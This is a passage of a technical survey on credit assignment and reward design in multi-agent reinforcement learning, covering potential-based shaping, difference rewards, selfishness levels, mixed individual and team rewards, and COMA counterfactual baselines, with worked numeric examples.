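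*Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a compromise called Difference Advantage Estimation. It multiplies the subtracted average by β at the current step, by β² at the next step, by β³ at the one after, and so on. At β = 1 it subtracts the full average at every step, as Dr.Reinforce does. At β = 0 it subtracts nothing. (The formula also uses forecasts of the team's future return, which the following example leaves out.)

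With β = 0.5, a repair at step 1 that leads to a team reward of 10 at step 2 gets a credit of 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 7.5. Leaving the machine broken gets at most 3, even if the agent always helps afterwards. So the agent learns to repair the machine, though if it always helps, the margin between the two choices is smaller than under the team return. The paper describes β as controlling a trade-off between bias and credit assignment.

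## Potential-based shaping with several learners

Unlike difference rewards, which replace the team reward, shaping keeps it and adds a bonus for progress. This helps when the team reward arrives rarely or late, but a poorly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behavior. Devlin and colleagues recall a program that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal but learned to ride in circles, because it received a small reward for every moment it stayed balanced.

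In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its shaping potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor the agent learns with. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

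$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. For example, the agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it enters s₁ and loses Φ(s₁) when it leaves one step later, a loss that discounting reduces to γΦ(s₁). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't affect where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

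### An example with three states

Suppose a robot is holding some waste. From its starting point, it can drop the waste in a nearby bin for a reward of 8, which ends the episode, or walk to a halfway point for no reward. From there, it can take the waste to a recycling station for a reward of 10, which also ends the episode, or walk back. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 at the start, 6 at the halfway point and 0 once the episode ends.

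| Route | Rewards | Return | Bonuses | Return with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start, end | 8 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| start, halfway, end | 0, 10 | 9 | 3.4, −6 | 7 |
| start, halfway, start, end | 0, 0, 8 | 6.48 | 3.4, −4.2, −2 | 4.48 |

Shaping lowers every return by 2 and changes when the reward arrives. Walking to the halfway point now earns 3.4 instead of 0, and the delivery earns 4 instead of 10.

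Giving the final state the highest potential can make the robot learn the worse route. Suppose this potential is 20. The bonuses then add 16 to the return of the short route, for a total of 24. The route through the halfway point reaches the end one step later, so its bonuses add only 14.2, for a total of 23.2. The robot would therefore learn to take the short route to the nearby bin.

Devlin and colleagues avoid this by ending every episode with an extra transition to a state that has zero potential and that the agent never leaves. The shaping reward for this transition is minus the potential of the last real state. Tasks that never end don't need this step as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γ^N shrinks to zero.

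The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the learner. *SAT-MARL* (2020) mostly used 0.95 for learning but 1 for shaping in its experiments. If the waste robot used 0.9 for learning and 1 for shaping, it would gain 4 for walking to the halfway point and lose 4 for walking back. But the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 3.6, so the robot would profit from going back and forth. *SAT-MARL* acknowledges that the guarantee no longer holds, but reports that the mismatch made little practical difference in one of its scenarios.

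### Each agent with its own potential

Each agent i can have its own potential Φ_i, which assigns a number to each state of the whole system. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that shaping rewards with these potentials leaves the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves the same result by a different method and adds a converse.

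This holds because, when the policies of all other agents are fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem in which shaping lowers the return of each of its policies by the same amount, Φ_i(s₀). Shaping therefore doesn't change agent i's best replies. This is true for every agent, so the equilibria don't change either, even if only some agents receive shaping.

Lu and colleagues' proof works state by state. Let Q_i(s, a) be agent i's expected discounted reward if the agents take joint action a in state s and then follow their equilibrium policies, and let V_i(s) be the average of Q_i over the equilibrium actions in s.

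- At an equilibrium, agent i can't raise its average Q_i in any state by changing its own action probabilities.
- Subtracting Φ_i(s) from Q_i doesn't affect this, because Φ_i(s) is the same for every action in that state.
- Q_i is the expected reward R_i plus γ times the value of the next state. Adding and subtracting γΦ_i(s′) gives

$$Q_i(s,a)-\Phi_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R_i+\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)+\gamma\big(V_i(s')-\Phi_i(s')\big)\Big]$$

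- The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, and the last is the discounted value of the next state after the same subtraction. This is exactly the equation that action values have to satisfy in the shaped game.

So the same policies form an equilibrium of the shaped game, where agent i's value in state s is lower by Φ_i(s). The converse also holds, because removing the bonus is the same as shaping with the potential −Φ_i.

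If every agent starts from the team reward, each agent's shaped return is G minus a number that no agent can affect. The shaped return is therefore an aligned reward over the whole episode, unlike a per-step difference reward. The number also stays the same when several agents change their policies together, so a group can't raise its own shaped returns while lowering G. But each agent's return is still as noisy as G. With shaping, an agent can learn sooner that things are going well, but not whether its own behaviour is the reason.

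#### What the converse says

Lu and colleagues' converse is that a bonus based on states changes the equilibria of at least one game if it is not potential-based. They construct such a game with three states, where agent 1 can go from the first state to the third either directly or through the second. The other agents' actions have no effect.

Suppose a bonus adds 2 for each of the detour's two steps and 1 for the direct move, with no discounting. Potentials could not produce these bonuses, because both routes would need the same total, and the detour's total is 3 higher. Now let the direct move have a real reward of 1.5, half of that difference, and everything else a reward of 0. The direct move is better without the bonus, at 1.5 against 0, but the bonus makes the detour better, at 4 against 2.5.

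A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in some games. Difference rewards, for example, aren't potential-based, but they preserve the equilibria of every one-shot game. Only one agent in Lu and colleagues' game has a choice that matters, so the converse doesn't depend on interaction between learners.

### Shaping as a first guess

If the potentials don't change, shaping has the same effect as giving the learner better initial estimates. Wiewiora proved this in 2003 for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the error

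$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Suppose one robot learns without shaping and starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. A second robot learns with shaping and starts with estimates of 0, so its estimates are lower by Φ(s). If both have the same experience, the second robot's error is

$$\begin{aligned}
& r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)\big]\\
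&= r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The potentials cancel, so both robots make the same corrections and the gap between their estimates never changes. The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so the robots rank the actions in the same order and behave identically.

The ideal first guess for each state is its true value under the best policy. In the waste example, these values are 9 at the start and 10 at the halfway point. With these as potentials, the right action earns 0 in each state, while using the nearby bin earns −1 and walking back earns −1.9. The robot can then choose correctly by looking only at the next reward.

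Lu and colleagues note that a designer usually can't calculate such values without a full model of the environment. In a game with several equilibria, a state can also have a different value under each one, so the designer would first have to decide which equilibrium the agents should learn.

### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to update the potentials as the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the equilibria still stay the same if the agent pays back, on leaving a state, exactly the potential that the state had when the agent entered it. The bonus is then

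$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent entered s and s′.

Suppose the halfway point has a potential of 6 when the waste robot arrives, and the designer lowers it to 1 before the robot leaves. If the shaping reward for leaving subtracts 6, the potentials cancel as before. If it subtracts only 1, the return of the recycling route rises from 9 to 11.5 while the return of the nearby bin still falls from 8 to 6, so the shaping now favours the recycling route. Even when the right amount is subtracted, changing potentials are no longer equivalent to a set of initial estimates.

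*MARS-RA* (2026) uses this form of bonus for teams of embodied agents. It derives the potentials from agents' contribution scores that change during training. The claim that the equilibria stay the same relies on the 2012 proof, so it also requires the potential to be zero at the end of each episode.

### The same equilibria, a different outcome

These proofs concern which equilibria exist, not which one the agents will learn. Suppose two robots each enter a north room or a south room and then work there for one step. The team's reward is 10 if both are in the north room, 6 if both are in the south room and 0 if they split up. Meeting in either room is an equilibrium, but meeting in the north room is better.

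Suppose a designer wrongly believes that the south room is more promising and gives each robot a potential of 5 for being there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot gains 4.5 for going in and loses 5 one step later, so the two cancel after discounting. But a robot learns about the gain before it learns about the loss, so both robots may go south at first. By the time their estimates include the loss, each finds the other in the south room, where staying together is worth 5.4 and going north alone is worth nothing. A potential on the north room instead could have led them to the better equilibrium by the same process.

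*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) makes the same criticism of shaping functions that the designer fixes in advance, and instead treats the choice of function as an optimisation problem. But learners without shaping don't always find the best equilibrium either. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners with some randomness in their behaviour tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one for an agent that is unsure what the others will do. For example, two hunters might get 10 each if they hunt a deer together and nothing if they hunt it alone, while either can always catch a hare worth 7. A hunter who thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt either animal should take the hare, although both would be better off with the deer. A potential that favours hunting the deer could help.

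### Combining shaping with difference rewards

Devlin and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of the two methods. Difference rewards remove noise from other agents, while shaping preserves the equilibria but usually needs someone who knows the task to design the potentials. They proposed two combinations:

| Reward | Formula for each step | Hand-made potential? | Equilibria preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
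| Team reward with shaping | G(s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | yes | those of the team reward |
| Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) | G(s′) + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ) | no | those of the team reward |
| Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) | G(s′) − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | yes | those of the difference reward |

Here G(s₋ᵢ) is the value G would have in state s without agent i. CaP uses it as the potential, so for an agent that observes only its own surroundings, the potential of the same place can change between visits. CaP's guarantee therefore depends on the proof for changing potentials.

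CaP and difference rewards use the same counterfactual in opposite ways. In the earlier example with the broken machine, the team would earn 10 at step 2 without agent 1's help if the machine works, and 0 if it doesn't. The difference reward subtracts this amount, which discourages the repair, whereas CaP rewards the agent for raising it. If agent 1 repairs the machine, CaP gives it 10 immediately and 10 − 10 = 0 at step 2. If it doesn't, CaP gives it 0 and then 4. In both cases, the total equals the team reward.

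#### The beach

On Devlin and colleagues' beach with 100 agents and five sections, half the agents start on the second section and half on the fourth. In the version with one move per episode, the middle section is the only one that both halves can reach.

The best arrangement has a G of 10.30 and requires 72 agents on one section, which here can only be the middle one. Suppose instead that 43 agents in the first half choose the first section and 7 choose the second, while in the other half 8 choose the middle section, 8 the fourth and 34 the last. G is then only 8.03, yet no single agent can raise it by choosing differently. Many agents would have to switch to the middle section together to escape this equilibrium.

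Devlin and colleagues tested four hand-made potentials, each worth 10 in certain places and 0 elsewhere:

| Potential | Where an agent has a potential of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Overcrowd One | on its assigned section, with 72 agents assigned to the middle and seven to each other section |
| Middle | on the middle section |
| Spread | on its assigned section, with 20 agents assigned to each |
| Overcrowd All | on any section with 8 to 13 visitors |

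With Overcrowd One, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone. (Devlin and colleagues count a run as converged at the first ten consecutive episodes that are all within 5% of the final average.) But this potential encodes each agent's place in the best arrangement. A designer who knows that much hardly needs the agents to learn, so the speed-up is weak evidence of how much an ordinary rule of thumb would help.

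Middle was the best potential for agents that learned from the team reward, although it is much cruder than Overcrowd One. A likely reason is that it leads both halves to crowd the one section they share, which steers them away from equilibria with two crowds. Average scores can't confirm this, because agents that haven't finished learning also score lower.

The Overcrowd All potential made the final result worse for both the team reward and the difference reward. It favours sections with at most 13 visitors, so it pulls agents away from the large crowd that the best arrangement needs. Even so, DRiP with a bad potential ended up as good as the team reward with its best potential.

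CaP did significantly better than the team reward alone, but worse than the team reward with Overcrowd One. In the version with five moves per episode, the team reward with Overcrowd One did much worse than before, and CaP did better than it. DRiP performed best in both versions. Devlin and colleagues report very similar results for the bar problem. The largest earlier test of potential-based shaping in a team had only five agents, so these experiments are good evidence that shaping can help in large teams.

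The reason CaP helped is less clear. Devlin and colleagues suggest that it draws agents to states where the others are doing well, as it would in the machine example. But on the beach the other agents don't react to an agent's position during an episode, so the agent can't affect its own potential. CaP doesn't cancel the noise from the other agents either, because it adds the counterfactual for the new state, whereas the difference reward subtracts it.

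#### The grid

In the grid task, the four agents start near the centre and the four points of interest lie near the corners. An agent within two steps of a point gets the point's full value. Further away, the value is divided by the square of the distance, and beyond ten steps it is zero. The hand-made potential is the agent's distance from the centre. It doesn't encode where the points are or which one is most valuable, so it is a fairer test than the assigned sections on the beach.

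On the 10-by-10 grid, CaP again beat the team reward, and DRiP beat every other method. The local reward had performed as well as the difference reward without shaping, but did worse than the difference reward when the potential was added to both.

On the 100-by-100 grid, where the local reward had beaten the difference reward, DRiP scored highest, up to 196% above the difference reward alone. The potential probably helped so much because an agent near the centre is far more than ten steps from any corner. Until it gets closer, its difference reward is zero whatever it does, while the potential rewards every step outwards.

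Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when the equilibria must be guaranteed to stay the same, and DRiP otherwise. Using both at once typically did worse than using the difference reward alone. They attribute this to the two methods containing the same information, so that combining them only adds noise.

### Potentials from machine-learning models and task descriptions

Recent methods try to obtain shaping rewards automatically. They are usually claimed to preserve the equilibria or the best policies, but the claims rest on different assumptions.

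#### Asking a vision-language model

In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of 11 simulated footballers. Episodes last up to 3,000 steps, and the players get a reward only when they score a goal. The method draws the state of the match as a picture and uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to measure how well the picture fits an instruction such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack." The potential equals this measure of fit, except at the final step, where the potential is zero.

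The proof assumes that the instruction never changes. In practice, every 50 rounds of training, a second model takes a video of the latest episode as input and selects the next instruction from a list. The guarantee still holds if the instruction changes only between episodes, or if the shaping reward for leaving a state subtracts the potential that state had when the agent entered it.

The method had a higher win rate than the same learning algorithm without shaping. It also beat a version whose potential was an estimate, based on data from the 2018 World Cup, of how likely possession at each spot on the pitch was to lead to a goal.

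Ma and colleagues' other tests illustrate how much shaping affects learning even when the equilibria stay the same. Teams trained with a single instruction developed distinct styles. Those told to attack took many shots, and those given an instruction about dribbling made many passes. The weight of the bonus also mattered, as the win rate was low at a weight of 1 and results were best at 0.5. Multiplying the bonus by a constant is the same as multiplying all the potentials by it, so in theory neither the instruction nor the weight should change the equilibria.

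#### Marking finished tasks

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a task, such as reaching one token and then another, in rooms with doors that open only while an agent stands on a button. The team earns a reward of 1 if all the agents complete their tasks. An automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving between them, tracks each agent's progress, and the agent's potential rises from 0 to 1 when its own task is complete.

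None of the teams trained without shaping got past poor solutions. With shaping, agents learned to hold doors open for each other. One agent with no task of its own opened a door so the other could take a shortcut. Its potential was 1 from the start, so it must have learned to help from the team reward rather than from the shaping bonus.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues rely on Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 proof for their claim that shaping doesn't change the best policies. The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, but their definition makes no exception for the last step. Whether the proof applies therefore depends on how the training program handles the end of an episode.

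Suppose an agent can either finish its own task for certain and leave its partner locked in, or hold the door, which gives a 0.4 chance that both finish and a 0.6 chance that neither does. If the final potential is zero and discounting is negligible, holding the door is worth 0.4 and leaving is worth 0. If the agent keeps its potential of 1, holding the door is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and leaving is worth 1, so the agent would learn to leave.

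#### Learning a reward from rankings

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) replace the original reward with one from a neural network, without using potentials. They train the network to rank stretches of experience in the same order as the original reward does. They prove that the replacement leaves the equilibria unchanged if both rewards rank all of an agent's possible trajectories identically, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow.

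The proof also assumes no randomness. With randomness, two rewards can rank every outcome identically and still differ in which action has the higher average reward, as with the square-root reward that sent a rover to the wrong crater. The rankings are also unlikely to match exactly in practice. In the experiments, agents received their accumulated reward every 20 steps, but the network compared stretches of only 16 steps, some of which contained no reward.

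The method can still be useful without the guarantee. Abboud and Gal tested it with 8, 16 and 32 agents that navigated to a series of goals on a crowded grid. With delayed rewards, their agents generally collected more of the original reward than agents without shaping or with a potential based on distance to the goal. The advantage disappeared when the original reward arrived at every step. If agents explored too little, they sometimes kept stepping back and forth to collect a small reward half the time, and the network learned to reinforce this behavior.

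In these experiments, each agent's original reward is based on progress along its own route. Even if shaping were guaranteed to preserve the equilibria, they would be the equilibria of a game in which agents have no direct reason to make way for each other.

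## Individual bonuses that turn agents selfish

Designers often reward each agent for its own output, add bonuses for subgoals, or mix an agent's own reward with the team's. In general, such rewards are neither aligned with the team's reward nor potential-based, so agents may learn to increase their own rewards in ways that reduce the team's.

Suppose two waste robots share a bin with room for two items. Each robot spends the whole episode either collecting six items of waste or repeatedly emptying the bin. G is the number of items delivered.

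| G | Robot 2 collects | Robot 2 empties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 collects | 2 | 6 |
| Robot 1 empties | 6 | 0 |

Under the team reward, the robots do different jobs in every equilibrium where no robot chooses at random. The designer then adds a bonus of 1 for each item a robot picks up, because a robot must pick up waste before delivering it.

| Rewards of robots 1 and 2 | Robot 2 collects | Robot 2 empties |
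| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 collects | 8, 8 | 12, 6 |
| Robot 1 empties | 6, 12 | 0, 0 |

Collecting now gives a robot more reward whatever the other robot does, so both robots collect, and G is 2 instead of 6. The bonus breaks the alignment condition because, if one robot is collecting, the other increases its own reward by 2 when it switches from emptying to collecting, while G falls by 4. The switch earns six bonuses, which outweigh the fall in G whenever the bonus is above 2/3 per item.

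A potential-based bonus of any size would do no harm, because a robot would lose each bonus when it delivered the item or the episode ended. In a simulated rescue task in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), rewards learned from a language model's rankings penalised an agent when its teammate made progress and it did nothing notable itself. An ordinary penalty would give agents a reason to hinder each other, but these rewards are potential-based, so the penalty should cancel out over an episode.

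Rewarding each robot only for its own deliveries also leads both to collect. Each then delivers one item, whereas a robot that empties the bin gets no reward. A reward that gives weight w to own deliveries and 1 − w to G can avoid this. A robot that empties the bin while the other collects then receives 6(1 − w), and would receive w + 2(1 − w) if it switched to collecting. The mixed reward is therefore aligned in this game when w is below 0.8.

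### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how large a share of the group's result agents need. If p_i is agent i's original payoff and SW is the sum of all the payoffs, its new payoff is

$$r_i = p_i + \alpha\, SW$$

The selfishness level is the smallest α, zero or more, at which some joint action with the highest possible SW is a Nash equilibrium.

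In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. Suppose both receive 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and its partner 0. Total welfare is 4 when both cooperate and 3 when only one does. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

$$2 + 4\alpha \ge 3 + 3\alpha$$

so the selfishness level is 1. At exactly α = 1, an agent receives the same payoff whether it cooperates or defects (6 if its partner cooperates, 3 if not), which makes all four outcomes equilibria. A designer would want a slightly larger α.

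Dividing the new payoff by 1 + α leaves the equilibria unchanged and makes the payoff a mixture, here half own payoff and half total welfare. If the designer uses average welfare instead of the total, its weight must be 2/3. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a related measure, the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while still resolving the dilemma by exchanging rewards. This share is also 2/3 in this prisoner's dilemma, but in more complex games researchers have to estimate it by training agents.

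Apt and Schäfer also give a shortcut, based on the ratio of an agent's gain from leaving the social optimum to the resulting loss of welfare. The largest such ratio, across all the ways an agent could gain by leaving, is the α that this optimum requires. If there are several optima, the selfishness level is the lowest α required by any optimum from which no agent would gain by moving to another optimum. A lone defector gains 1 and reduces the pair's welfare by 1, so the ratio is 1. When the waste robots are rewarded for their own deliveries, the robot that stops emptying the bin gains 1 and reduces the team's welfare by 4. The selfishness level is therefore 1/4, which matches the limit of 0.8 on the weight of own deliveries.

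The selfishness level can rise or fall as a group grows. If each cooperator loses 1 and gives every other agent 2, the level falls from 1 with two agents to about 0.05 with 11, because each act of cooperation helps more agents. In a public goods game, where agents pay into a pot that is doubled and divided equally, the level rises from 0.5 with four agents to 0.9 with 20, because contributors get back less of what they pay in.

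Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons. When agents can overuse a resource by any amount, a small excess may benefit an agent in proportion to its size but reduce welfare in proportion to its square. For example, an excess of 0.1 might gain the agent 0.1 and reduce welfare by 0.01, while an excess of 0.01 gains 0.01 and reduces welfare by 0.0001. The ratio of gain to loss rises from 10 to 100 and keeps growing as the excess shrinks, so no finite α removes the incentive to overuse entirely. A large α can still make the remaining excess very small.

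A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good outcome. It requires only one good equilibrium, and agents may settle on a bad one. The sum of the payoffs may also differ from what the designer wants. If the waste robots are rewarded only for picking items up, the sum is highest, at 12, when both collect, so the selfishness level is 0 even though the team delivers just two items.

### Why designers use such rewards anyway

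Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a shared one. Individual rewards can also be much more frequent. In football, for example, a designer can reward every good pass, shot or tackle as well as the rare goals. Potential-based bonuses could be just as frequent, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that in practice these bonuses don't ensure that agents find the best policy.

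Individual rewards also do little harm when agents rarely affect one another. Suppose G is the sum of the agents' local rewards. If agent i changes its action, the change in G is

$$\Delta G = \Delta L_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \Delta L_j$$

The local reward misleads agent i when the agent's effect on the others is opposite in sign to its own gain or loss, and larger. If agents seldom meet, this effect is usually zero, as in Devlin and colleagues' grid, where local rewards did well.

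The size of the interference matters as well as its frequency. If a robot saves ten seconds by parking in the only corridor but delays nine others by a minute each, the team loses almost nine minutes overall, even if this happens only once a day. The harm may also be delayed, as when a robot leaves a door shut and another needs to go through it an hour later.

### Changing the game on purpose

Changing the equilibria isn't always a mistake. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a road toll. Drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

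A toll equivalent to x hours on the second road produces this split, because drivers then compare 2x hours, including the toll, with 1 hour. Garrido-Merchán classifies the toll as a reward change that isn't potential-based and that alters the equilibria, which is the toll's purpose here. The toll equals the delay that one more driver causes the others, so each driver bears the full amount they add to total travel time.

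Paying agents for each other's success has the same purpose. The designer starts with agents that have competing interests and wants to replace a bad equilibrium. With football bonuses, the designer starts with a team reward whose equilibria are already the desired ones and only wants the agents to learn faster. Both approaches can produce the same mixture of own and team reward, but with football bonuses a change in the equilibria is an unwanted side effect.

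### Mixing own and shared reward

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) tested mixtures of individual and shared rewards in Cleanup, a game where six agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick. Apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, which earns no reward. The agents were divided into three pairs, and each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its own reward from apples, its pair's average and the average of all six. Radke and colleagues call the three weights, which add up to 1, the agent's "credo".

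They tried all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, gave every agent the same weights, and ran each combination eight times. The results below cover the last quarter of training.

| Weight on own reward | Weight on pair's average | Weight on average of all six | Average reward per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

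Agents that learned only from their own apples did worst. More surprisingly, putting a weight of 0.2 on each agent's own reward beat full sharing by 33%. Full sharing is a team reward, so the best joint policy is already an equilibrium under it. Mixing in some individual reward must therefore have helped the agents learn.

With full sharing, agents typically settled into four cleaners and two pickers, whereas with the mixture, two cleaned and four picked. Radke and colleagues suggest that the cleaners under full sharing received so much from other agents' apples that they never learned to pick any. This is plausible because under full sharing an apple is worth 1/6 to every agent, whoever picks it. With the mixture, an apple is worth 1/3 to the agent that picks it, 2.5 times as much as an apple another agent picks.

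The size of the improvement in a typical run is less certain. In the run that Radke and colleagues describe for the mixture, four of the six agents pick about 600 apples each, which averages 400 across all six. The reported average is 305.5, so that run was probably better than usual.

In a second experiment, 25 agents in five groups of five played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against random partners. In one setting, cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 5. Agents that received their group's average reward learned to cooperate with their own group, and almost all also cooperated with outsiders, although this cost their group 1 and brought it nothing in that round. Across nine combinations of costs and pairing odds, game theory predicted defection in eight, but these agents learned to cooperate in five. So learners can do better than their incentives suggest, but a designer can't count on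 them never discovering that defection earns more reward.

The best weights for shared and local rewards may change during training. In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, Mao and Gong (2020) found that either reward alone tended to produce suboptimal policies. Shared rewards can make agents lazy, and local rewards can make them selfish. Fixed mixtures of the two did better, and mixtures that adapted during training did best.

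### From individual to team reward

One way to adapt the weights is to start with individual rewards and move towards the team reward. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of this in simulated football, where agents controlled the attacking side's outfield players. The team received a reward of 1 for each goal. Individual agents earned bonuses for good shots, passes and possession, and lost reward for poor positioning. Each method had four training runs of 50 million steps.

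| Reward | Goals during training |
| --- | --- |
| Individual only | rose early, then fell after about 15 million steps |
| Team only | rose slowly, but reached the joint highest level |
| Sum of both | rose early, but ended below team only |
| Individual for 20 million steps, then team | rose again after the switch |
| Wang and colleagues' method | six per game within 5 million steps, and the joint highest level at the end |

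The other methods needed at least 20 million steps to reach six goals per game. The fall under individual rewards suggests that the players had learned to earn bonuses in ways that didn't lead to goals.

In Wang and colleagues' method, IRAT, each agent has an individual policy and a team policy. The individual policy learns from the individual bonuses and plays the training matches. The team policy learns from the team reward, using the experience gathered in those matches, and is the one used after training. Early in training, a penalty for differences between the two policies pulls the team policy towards the individual policy. This penalty fades, and another grows that pulls the individual policy towards the team policy. The bonuses therefore guide exploration at first but have little direct effect on the final objective.

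Three smaller tasks tested bonuses of different quality. In one, five predators earned a team reward only if at least two of them hit the same prey, and each also earned a bonus for approaching and hitting prey. This bonus helped, and agents trained on it alone came second only to IRAT. Agents that switched to the team reward halfway through training gradually lost what they had learned, because the team reward was too rare to maintain it.

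In another task, at least two agents had to reach a landmark together to discover it, and each agent's reward depended on its distance to the nearest undiscovered landmark. Discovering the first landmark suddenly increased that distance and lowered the agents' rewards, which led them to stop before reaching it. Most of the other methods never discovered more than one landmark. In the third task, three agents had to hit a tiny target at the same moment, which made collisions unavoidable, but their bonuses discouraged collisions.

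IRAT earned the highest team reward in all three tasks. The football result is good evidence that individual bonuses can save training time, but agents trained on the team reward alone eventually scored as many goals. IRAT also can't guarantee a good equilibrium, since the team policy learns from matches that the individual policy plays.

### Leaving out rewards an agent can't affect

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, avoid choosing a weight by counting other agents' rewards only from the moment when an agent's action could have affected them. If robot 1's action can't reach robot 2 for three steps, robot 1 ignores robot 2's rewards until then and counts them in full afterwards.

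The method uses a dependence graph, which records which agents can affect each other's next state. Each agent learns from its local reward if the graph has no links between agents, and from the team reward if every agent is linked to every other. With a correct graph, leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average gradient of the team's return, so leaving them out speeds up learning without changing the game. Le and Ta's upper bound on the number of samples needed is ten times lower for ten agents that never interact, and no lower when all of them interact at every step.

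When the graph isn't known, the method learns it by predicting one agent's action. If including a second agent's state from before and after the action makes the prediction clearly more certain, the first agent is probably affecting the second, so the method adds a link.

Le and Ta tested learned graphs on six foraging scenarios, using two standard learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

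| Algorithm | Local reward | Team reward | Dependence graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graphs did not improve results in SMAClite, a simulated combat benchmark. Le and Ta warn that their procedure can fail when agents affect each other more through their states than through their actions, as when a parked robot blocks a corridor. If the graph misses such a link, the robot learns without accounting for the delay it causes, as selfishly as it would from a local reward.

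## Counterfactual baselines in policy gradients

Individual bonuses make learning easier by changing what each agent maximises, but this change can also make agents selfish. A counterfactual baseline changes only the gradient estimate, not the team reward.

### Policy gradients and baselines

REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method behind Dr.Reinforce, moves the parameters θ of a robot's policy network in the direction

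$$\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where R_t is the discounted return from step t onwards. The gradient of log π is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and R_t sets how far to go.

If every return is positive, each update pushes up the probability of the action the robot tried, even if the action was bad. Better actions get larger pushes, so they become more likely than worse ones over many episodes, but until then the policy depends heavily on which actions the robot happened to try. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, fixes much of this problem because actions with below-average returns then become less likely.

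Actor-critic methods also replace the observed return with an estimate from a critic, a second network that predicts returns. The usual baseline is V(s), the average return from state s, and the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage. In a team, V(s) averages over all agents' actions, so each agent's advantage still includes the effects of what the other agents happened to do.

### How COMA computes an agent's credit

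Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, gave each agent a baseline of its own. Their method, COMA, does the following at each step of an episode:

- The centralised critic takes the state and all the agents' actions as input. It estimates Q(s, a), the team's expected return if the agents take joint action a now and follow their current policies afterwards.
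- For each agent i, the critic also estimates the return for every other action agent i could have taken, with everyone else's actions unchanged.
- COMA averages these values, including the one for the action taken, using the probabilities that agent i's policy gives to the actions. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
- Agent i's advantage is the value of the actual joint action minus the baseline, and it takes the place of R_t in the gradient.

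As a formula, the advantage is

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid \tau_i)\,Q(s,b,a_{-i})$$

where τ_i is agent i's own history of observations and actions, the only input to its policy.

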